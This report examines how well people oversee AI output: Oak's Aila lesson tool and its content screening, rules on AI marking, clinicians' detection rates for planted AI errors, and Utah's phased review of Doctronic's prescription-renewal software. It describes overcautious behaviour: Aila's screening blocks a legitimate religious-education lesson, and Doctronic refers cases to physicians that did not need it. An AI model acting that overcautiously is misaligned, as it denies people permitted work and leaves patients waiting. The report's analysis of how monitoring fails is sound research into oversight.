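The model that screens each section receives only the generated text, so Aila's instructions and the teacher's messages can't influence its scores. It scores the text from 1 to 5 in several categories, where 5 means no concern. A lower score for sensitive content, such as discrimination or a risky practical activity, produces a soft alert with guidance for the teacher. A lower score in a "toxic" category, such as encouraging violence, triggers a hard block, and Aila ends the session, withdraws the lesson and alerts Oak's staff. Teachers can appeal. Aila also does not write lessons on self-harm, which Oak considers too sensitive for AI, according to Urquhart (2026) in *Choosing AI for your school*.

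Oak deliberately made the screening oversensitive. As a result, Clark and colleagues write, Aila may block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" as soon as the teacher enters the title. If the same model checks the finished lesson, which covers religious views on such weapons for 15- and 16-year-olds, it may only recommend some guidance. Oak found this while testing the screening on complete lessons, and now tests it on lessons in sections, as teachers would produce them. Clark and colleagues, who all work for Oak, mention 45,000 lessons that users created but do not report how often the screening misses harmful content or blocks good lessons.

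None of these checks is designed to catch a wrong answer key. If the worksheet gives 3/4 + 1/8 as 4/12, it should still score 5 throughout, because it contains nothing violent or upsetting. Oak does use language models to judge lessons against its teaching standards, but mainly to find weaknesses in Aila and test whether changes have helped. Colleague AI, an American product, shows teachers a rating of a lesson plan's quality so that they can compare it with their own judgement, according to *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026). The rating is a useful second opinion, provided that teachers judge the plan themselves first.

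### What trials of lesson planning found

In 2024 the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, tested the general chatbot ChatGPT with science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds. Teachers who used it spent 31% less time on preparation than a group that used no generative AI. The charity has since tested Aila.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (October 2026) reports on a trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, with 464 teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds in 108 schools. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, one randomly chosen group could plan with Aila and the other had to avoid it, though both could use other AI tools. The Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes less than the other group. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no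 worse than the other group's, according to the foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*.

The trial is good evidence that Aila saves time, but much less than early reports suggested. At the launch, Booth reported in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant* Oak's finding that about 60 teachers had saved around three and a half hours a week, which is more than the trial's comparison group spent on preparation in total.

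The trial is weaker evidence about checking. Teachers in the Aila group used it for about 7% of their lessons in an average week, and less as the weeks went by. For a teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have to save almost half an hour on each to account for the whole difference in hours between the groups. That is possible for lessons planned from scratch, but teachers recorded their own hours and knew which group they were in. The trial also compared quality between groups of teachers, so it does not show how many errors Aila made or how many of them teachers corrected. Many teachers adapted Aila's output before using it, as Oak intends.

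The charity's next trial, from February to May 2027, will test whether guidance on using Microsoft Copilot saves college teachers time without making their materials worse.

### How good the generated material is

A generated lesson plan that reads well may still be inaccurate or unsuitable. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) compared high-school physics plans from five models, using three prompt structures for each. A standard readability formula rated DeepSeek's plans the easiest to read, at a US ninth-grade level, and put Claude's at about 20 years of education. DeepSeek's plans also scored worst on the study's hallucination index, at 2.83 against 2.00 for Grok's, which scored best. With so few plans per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. A more robust finding is that none of the three prompt structures produced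 learning objectives that required students to create anything. A teacher who notices this gap can quickly fix it.

Experts seem able to recognise better practice problems. In *StudentBench* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI lesson plans for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Students tended to raise fewer objections to answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred, with a correlation of 0.77 across the two sections of the test. The objections were not verified, and some were probably wrong. Adults preparing for graduate school are also far more likely to dispute an answer than nine-year-olds, who may copy the wrong method into their books.

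### Who must review lessons, feedback and marks

England's official guidance allows AI to help with lessons, feedback and marks, but is much stricter about marks in regulated qualifications.

| Output | Example | Who must review it in England |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching material | A worksheet on fractions | The teacher |
| Feedback to a pupil | A comment on homework | The teacher |
| A low-stakes mark | A score in a class quiz | The teacher |
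| A mark towards a qualification | A score on a GCSE paper, usually taken at 16 | A human assessor, who must make the judgement |

The Department for Education's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) tells teachers to check that whatever AI generates is accurate and appropriate. Final responsibility rests with the teacher and the school. The BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports that the department's training materials also limit AI to "low-stakes" marking and ask teachers to be open about using it. The guidance does not require teachers to record their checks.

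New York City's ban on grading with AI is stricter than England's approach. A teacher in England could let AI suggest the scores for a weekly fractions quiz and then check them, while a teacher in New York City would have to grade the quiz without AI. New York City's rule is easier to follow because nobody has to decide which marks are low-stakes. That decision can be hard to make in advance, since a series of quiz scores may later help a school decide which maths class a pupil joins.

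### Feedback on a pupil's work

Feedback takes more effort to check than a worksheet, because the teacher has to read the pupil's work as well as the comment. Suppose a pupil adds 3/4 and 1/8 by adding the tops and the bottoms, and writes 4/12 instead of 7/8. An AI tool replies, "Good work. Now simplify your answer to 1/3." A teacher who reads only the comments for a class of 30 would probably approve this one, because it is encouraging and 4/12 does simplify to 1/3. The pupil would then think the method was right.

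Biased feedback can be even harder to spot, because each comment may look reasonable by itself. When asked for a plan to help a pupil who keeps interrupting lessons, the tool might suggest a quiet conversation for one pupil and sanctions for another whose name suggests a different ethnic background. The teacher normally sees only one of these plans. Before approving the tool, a school could check for this by submitting the same description under many different names. This would be a better use of staff time than asking every teacher to look for bias in a single document.

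### Marks in regulated qualifications

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. It repeated this in *Using AI in marking* in January 2026. In July it updated its wider AI policy, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

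The rule against using AI as the sole marker follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what a learner has achieved (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*). Gateway, an awarding organisation, applies the rule both to its own marking and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual (2024) does not count software as AI if it applies a fixed marking scheme set by human experts, so a computer can still mark a multiple-choice paper.

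The term "sole marker" doesn't specify how much the person has to do. An assessor could click "accept" on 200 AI marks and be involved while barely judging the work. Awarding organisations have closed much of this gap. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* requires assessors to read every submission in full and to check the AI's output for accuracy, bias and fit with the marking criteria. Schools and colleges do not need NCFE's permission to use AI for this, but they must inform NCFE and tell the students. City & Guilds also requires a full review and holds assessors fully accountable for their marks. These requirements are sensible, but they use up much of the time that AI might have saved.

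Ofqual gives several reasons for keeping people in charge of high-stakes marking. It considers AI "nowhere near ready" to take over and warns that its accuracy can vary between groups of students. Better models could overcome much of that objection, but Ofqual's concern about appeals would be harder to resolve. Students can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, but an AI model's explanation of its mark may be unreliable. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

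Supporters of AI marking reply that human markers are inconsistent too. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that examiners get tired and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already double-mark and moderate. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system referred answers to a person when its confidence was low.

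That is promising, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often an ordinary examiner would have agreed with the same benchmark. Referral also works only if the system's confidence tends to be low when its mark is wrong. In England, the arrangement would probably break Ofqual's rule if no person judged the answers that weren't referred. Ofqual is more open to having people mark the answers and using AI to check for marks that seem out of line. Students could then still appeal against an examiner's judgement.

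### Whether the teacher's check is enough

Supporters of AI planning tools argue that teachers have always worked with materials they could not fully trust, downloading worksheets from strangers and correcting mistakes in textbooks. Oak reports that most users of its ready-made lessons adapt them by hand. Supporters see AI output as another draft for teachers to improve, which saves them time they badly need. In a poll covered by Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, half of teachers thought AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours, and one in ten said it had added to their work.

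Critics object that nobody records whether the teacher did the review, and that one error can reach a whole class. Half of teachers say their school has no AI policy, according to *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, an article by Third Space Learning, which sells tutoring to schools.

The more serious objection is that teachers who do not know a subject well may be unable to check AI's output. An older version of the Department for Education's guidance, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, acknowledges that people can sense-check AI's results only if they already have some knowledge to compare them with. Urquhart similarly warns that non-specialists and new teachers may not notice errors. In the Aila trial, teachers who were new or less confident in their subject benefited most, and teachers found the tool particularly useful for unfamiliar topics, which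 they are least able to check.

A teacher who is unsure about fractions may not catch a mistake in an Aila lesson, which weakens the argument that teachers will use their professional judgement to catch what the software misses. Aila isn't a bad choice for that teacher, though, because the alternatives are planning the lesson alone or finding a worksheet online, and either could contain the same mistake. It would be safer to start from one of Oak's existing lessons and have a colleague who knows the subject check the answer key.

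### Compared with a clinician's signature

Oak can see the changes a teacher makes inside Aila, but not whether the teacher opened the worksheet after downloading it. If a parent later complains that the worksheet teaches a wrong method, the school may have no record of who checked it. By contrast, a physician who signs a discharge summary leaves a name and a time in a permanent record. Marking for qualifications is closer to clinical practice, because a named assessor is accountable for the mark and the student can ask for a review.

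Clinicians and teachers also face different professional consequences. In Texas, a clinician who repeatedly fails to review AI-generated records can lose their licence. In England, a regulator can ban a teacher for serious misconduct, but a careless answer key is far less serious than that, and a ban for it would be excessive. The harm from a wrong answer key is also usually slower and easier to repair than the harm from a wrong prescription.

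Requiring teachers to sign off every worksheet would take more time than it is worth. There is a stronger case for a signature when a school stores a generated lesson for other teachers to use. Six classes might learn from it over several years, and each new teacher could reasonably assume that someone had already checked the answers. Recording who checked them and when would take a few seconds.

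## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Clinicians, traders and teachers catch only some of the errors in AI output. If a share *e* of outputs contains a serious error and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors, then a share *e* × (1 − *d*) of all outputs still contains one after review. If *e* is 5% and *d* is 60%, that share is 2%. At these rates, a hospital that files 1,000 AI summaries a week would file about 20 with a serious error that a clinician had missed when approving them.

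Reviewers can also spoil correct work, for example by deleting a true statement that looks odd. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct outputs, review adds *f* × (1 − *e*) new errors. If *f* is 1%, the total in the example above rises from 2% to almost 3%, which is still better than the 5% without review. These added errors matter more when the AI is more reliable. If it makes serious errors in only 1% of outputs, reviewers who catch 60% of them leave 0.4% and add about 1%, so review raises the total from 1% to about 1.4%.

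### What an approval rate can hide

A hospital can easily count how many drafts its clinicians approve, but it can't work out *d* from that number. In every row of this table, reviewers approve 97% of all drafts and reject only drafts that contain an error.

| Drafts with a serious error (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Approval rate | Drafts with an error after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
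| 5% | 60% | 97% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 27% |

An approval rate doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch, because perfect reviewers of a good system and careless reviewers of a terrible one can have the same rate. A high rate of agreement between doctors and an AI system has the same weakness. To estimate *d*, the hospital needs a separate count of the errors, which it can get by thoroughly checking a sample or planting known errors.

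### Busy reviewers and rare errors

Clinicians in Shemtob and colleagues' study needed about seven minutes to read one record, so a physician with 40 AI summaries a day would need more than four and a half hours to check them all against the records. Suppose she has time to check only ten, and catches 80% of the errors in those but 10% of the errors in the other 30. Overall, she catches 27.5% of the errors (*d*). If *e* is 5%, about 3.6% of the summaries still contain a serious error after her review, compared with 1% if she had time to read every record.

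Tiredness probably lowers *d* further. The registration of a trial on AI-assisted diagnosis, reproduced by MedPath, lists fatigue, time pressure and high volume among the things that can worsen automation bias. The trial gave all its physicians the same 75 minutes, so it did not measure the effect of time pressure.

People also find it hard to keep looking for something they rarely see. Baum and colleagues point out that people's attention drifts when they monitor an automated system, and that anomalies become familiar. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of errors when the AI system improves. Suppose a new version cuts the serious error rate, *e*, from 5% to 3%, but reviewers relax and the share of those errors they catch, *d*, falls from 60% to 20%. The share of outputs with a serious error after review rises from 2% to 2.4%. If the new version instead cuts *e* to 1%, fewer serious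 errors remain than before, even if reviewers catch none.

### Physicians and planted errors

The simulation closest to routine sign-off involved messages to patients. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained significant errors:

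- a typo in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, so the detection rate *d* was at most 35%. Only one physician caught and corrected all four errors. At least 52 of the 360 replies, or about one in seven, would have been sent with a significant error. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

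Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without changing it. At least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly counted this second group as careful.

All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have missed the same symptoms when writing their own replies. With 20 physicians and four errors, its estimate of *d* is also rough.

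Specialists seem to do much better when their only task is to find errors. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged the errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors, none significant. These counts may include errors other than the planted ones, but they suggest that experts can catch well over half of such errors with few false alarms.

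### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Physicians who ask AI for a diagnosis can be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases.

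These averages cover all six cases, so the effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than they suggest. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without planted errors, it got only about 62% right on the other three. Both groups had AI, so these results don't show how physicians would have done without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

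*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment with 27 radiologists that found a larger effect. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
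|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Errors were unusually common in these experiments, appearing in 4 of 18 messages, 3 of 6 cases and 12 of 40 mammograms. In practice, *d* could be lower, because reviewers who see fewer errors may relax, or higher, because physicians can examine the patient and ask questions.

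Other results are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after they saw the AI's output, and improved more often. But the 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. It shows that *e* and *d* together caused little harm in that trial, which could happen with a very accurate model even if *d* were low.

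*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This makes wholesale copying unlikely but doesn't show that the physicians would have caught a wrong assessment.

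### Teachers and traders

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested experimentally whether people check AI's work less critically than a colleague's. The researchers showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, and labelled the score as coming from either AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

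The researchers measured the gap between the teachers' revised marks and a fair mark. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as AI's rather than a colleague's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work left a pupil 5 marks short, those who thought AI had marked it would leave the pupil about 6 marks short.

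This is strong evidence that the label itself affects review, because the work and the error were the same. It doesn't measure the detection rate, which is the share of teachers who noticed that the score was wrong. The teachers also had only a score to correct, and *d* could be higher or lower when checking an answer key or a page of feedback.

None of these experiments involved traders or other financial staff. Citigroup's trader failed to review an order properly when he dismissed the alerts, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. The results for physicians don't transfer easily to traders, who may have seconds to decide and can often compare an order with a known price or total.

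### Following wrong advice and failing to act

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a physician might prescribe a drug that an AI summary recommends even though the patient has mentioned an allergy to it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. For example, a physician might never ask about a patient's timolol eye drops because the summary left them out.

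Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to highlight important content that AI summaries had left out. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. They knew to look for omissions, so clinicians in a busy practice would probably find fewer.

Omissions may not always be harder to catch than other errors, even though they leave nothing on the page to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. The amount of source material probably matters a great deal. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that omissions are likely to go undetected when a patient's record is long.

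Urgency makes both types of error more likely, which is partly why FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. The experiments here did not vary urgency, but the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study needed more than 11 minutes per review and still missed half the omissions. A physician who has to decide on treatment within five minutes can't spend that long checking.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors

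Showing reviewers the reasons for a recommendation can make wrong advice more persuasive, even though it seems an obvious way to help them catch errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an AI assistant that cites its sources. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians working in dermatology recorded an answer, saw CORA's, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

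In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. This does not prove that the citations misled them, because the physicians judged the citations themselves and may have found some wrong answers convincing anyway. Still, a link to a source doesn't ensure that the reader will use it to find the error. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations.

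Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer should make bad advice easier to resist, but Chanda and colleagues' study can't show whether it does, because every physician recorded an answer first. They still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The order may therefore matter less for average accuracy than one might expect. Recording answers first also lets the hospital see how often AI changes a physician's mind for the worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong.

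There is better evidence for a warning about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light might also help less in practice, because other models may detect a planted error but make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally.

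Bedi and colleagues tested software that flagged possible omissions by highlighting passages in the source that looked important and were probably missing from the summary. With the flags, the clinicians themselves detected 60.3% of the omissions, up from 50.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians and the flags together identified 79.0%, with no increase in review time. But the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags, according to an automated check.

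A second reviewer who catches 60% of the errors that the first one missed would cut the share of outputs with a serious error from 2% to 0.8%. This assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder for the other to find. That may not hold, since wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience in the mammogram experiment. It would be safer if the second reviewer formed an opinion from the source without seeing the AI's answer.

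The second reviewer could also be another AI model. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of asking a language model to judge clinical notes against transcripts, and all were close to chance at detecting omissions. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

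This also limits how far a hospital can cut the number of reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and software selects 200 summaries for review, including 40 of the 50. With more time for each summary, reviewers might catch 80% of those 40 errors, so 18 of the 50 would get through. If they reviewed all 1,000 summaries and caught 60% of the errors, 20 would get through. But if the 200 selected summaries included only 25 of the errors, 30 would get through even if reviewers still caught 80% of those they saw. A hospital that used Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method to choose notes for review would not review 63% of the notes with an omission.

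A hospital could measure *d* by planting errors during routine work, though none of these experiments tested whether this keeps reviewers alert. Before a draft took effect, someone would have to remove every planted error the reviewer missed. The hospital would also need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. The errors should also be realistic and serious. All the errors planted in *RadMatch* were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant.

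### The argument over mandatory human review

Critics of mandatory review argue that it legitimises weak systems. A hospital committee may accept a tool that makes serious errors in 10% of its outputs because a clinician will check everything. If *d* is 35%, the highest value that the patient-message simulation suggests, 6.5% of outputs still contain a serious error after review. An unreviewed tool with a 5% error rate would do better. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the experiment with teachers, calls the promise that "a human will check the AI's work" the standard reassurance about AI.

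The critics can also point to tests in which the human reviewer seems to make the result worse. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that CORA alone was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated its citations. Across all their questions, physicians who had seen CORA's answers were right 82.6% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but *AI Consilium* also cites trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform AI alone.

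Defenders of human review reply that these tests leave out much of what a reviewer contributes. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so it doesn't test whether a physician would think to ask a breathless patient about eye drops. Defenders claim only that trained reviewers add protection when they have time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse. In the speech-recognition notes that O'Kane and colleagues describe, review removed most of the clinically significant errors, which supports this claim, although mistakes in a transcript are unusually easy to recognise.

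Training is the condition with the least evidence. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) argues in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that clinicians need to learn how to judge AI output, but presents this as a hypothesis and finds no validated test of the necessary skills. The physicians in Pakistan had completed such training and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done even worse without the training.

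The critics are right about rules that require only a signature, because such rules don't establish whether *d*, the share of errors reviewers catch, is 10% or 90%. Their argument is much weaker where someone has measured *d*. Removing the reviewer from a weak system would let all of its errors through, so it is better to keep the reviewer but not count on them when deciding whether the system is good enough. Until a hospital or school has measured *d* for its own staff, it should use a tool only if it could tolerate the harm if most of the tool's errors got through.

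## Moving from approval of every action to checks afterwards

A deployer that trusts an agent enough can stop approving each action and review the actions later, first all of them and then a sample. Trading firms do something similar when they expand an algorithm's use after small pilot trades go well. Utah is testing the approach with software from the company Doctronic, which has handled residents' requests to renew medicines they already take since January 2026. The pilot started at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, with a physician releasing every renewal, and is supposed to reach A3, with the software renewing prescriptions by itself.

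### What Utah's waiver allows

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescription renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited time to see how a product performs. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of Doctronic's waiver. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software renew prescriptions, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals. This protection applies only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Privacy law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

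The agreement runs for 12 months from signing, and the state can extend it once, by up to another 12 months. Without an extension, it was due to end in October 2026.

A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, says in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a newer Utah pilot raises the question of whether its software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The same question applies to Doctronic, whose executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

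The agreement lists 192 medicines that the software may renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. They include birth control, some blood thinners, and drugs for asthma, high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not renew controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

### From the request to the pharmacy

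The list includes timolol, the eye drops that may have caused the breathlessness of the patient with asthma. If she asked Doctronic to renew them, the request would go through these steps:

1. An outside service verifies her identity.
2. She uploads a photograph of the bottle or label. If the software cannot match it to her, it turns her away and gives her a technical support address.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a national source of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, it refers her to a physician.
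4. It asks why she takes the drops, how well they work, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends the renewal or refers her to a physician licensed in Utah.

The software should refer this patient because of her asthma. It must also refer cases that fall outside the guidelines, are medically complicated, contain conflicting information or suggest that a medicine is causing harm. But it can only do so if it recognises these problems. If she does not mention her asthma and the software does not infer it from an inhaler in her prescription record, it may recommend the drops.

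Patients and pharmacists can also involve a physician without relying on the software. A patient can ask for one at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to Doctronic's physicians. Pharmacists can do this more easily because the renewal must state that AI generated it.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
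| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review |

Under the agreement, the 250 are the first patients "processed through the system", whatever drugs they take, although some reports give the figure as 250 for each class of drug. The drug list has nine classes, so counting each class separately could have required physicians to approve renewals for 2,250 patients before phase two.

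Counting all patients together also means phase one may barely test some risky drugs. Only five of the 192 medicines are in the class of drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients requested every medicine equally often, about six or seven of the first 250 would request one of those five. The true number depends on what patients ask for, and the agreement sets no minimum.

Descriptions of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every decision. The agreement is more authoritative, although the director of the AI office can amend the plan in writing.

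The agreement names several things to measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the software must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can begin. The state can therefore use its judgement, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Doctronic has passed.

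### Results from the first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for example when the patient needed a new laboratory test.

Physicians' agreement with the recommended renewals is reported as both 91% and 97%. The first physician to review a renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and often considered the extra information unnecessary. The 97% is the share of recommended renewals that either physician found appropriate.

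For 1,000 requests, these percentages would give roughly the following numbers.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Referred to a physician | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Referred to a physician | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

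The 91% figure is the better measure of how one physician's judgement compares with the software's. The 97% figure could not have been lower than the 91%, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals on which the first had disagreed with the software. If both physicians had been required to agree with the software, the figure would have been at most 91%.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, argues that reviewers agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This makes the 91% agreement rate less worrying than it sounds. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from information the software had gathered. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

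Overly cautious referrals make patients wait unnecessarily for a physician. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of these cases. If it approved all of them, the share of requests recommended for renewal would rise from 72% to about 81%. The extra renewals would be cases the software had considered doubtful, so the existing agreement rate would provide little evidence about them. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

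### What 250 or 1,000 safe cases can show

Suppose the software seriously harms a share *p* of patients. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the highest rate of serious harm still reasonably compatible with that record and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Cases without serious harm | Upper bound on the harm rate |
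|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if phase two recorded no serious harm, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 3 patients in 1,000. If Doctronic later renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, the higher rate would mean 300 serious harms a year. To decide whether this uncertainty is acceptable, the state would need to know how often ordinary renewals cause serious harm, since busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review.

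The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm. An unsuitable blood pressure drug might damage a patient's kidneys over many months, after a physician had reviewed the renewal and found nothing wrong. Fierce Healthcare reports that many patients return for second or third prescriptions, which makes the cases less independent. Five renewals for one healthy person provide less evidence than five renewals for five people with different conditions.

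In phase three, reviewers would also probably miss rare errors. If the software issued 1,000 renewals in a month and five were unsafe, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time. A 5% sample would miss them about 77% of the time. The quarterly analysis would not help much here, because it covers cases the software referred, not those it wrongly approved. Sampling a larger share of renewals for blood thinners than for vitamin D would make better use of the same number of reviews.

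### What physician approval hides

The 1.2% bound for the first 250 patients applies to the software and the physician together, not to the software alone, because a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient receives it.

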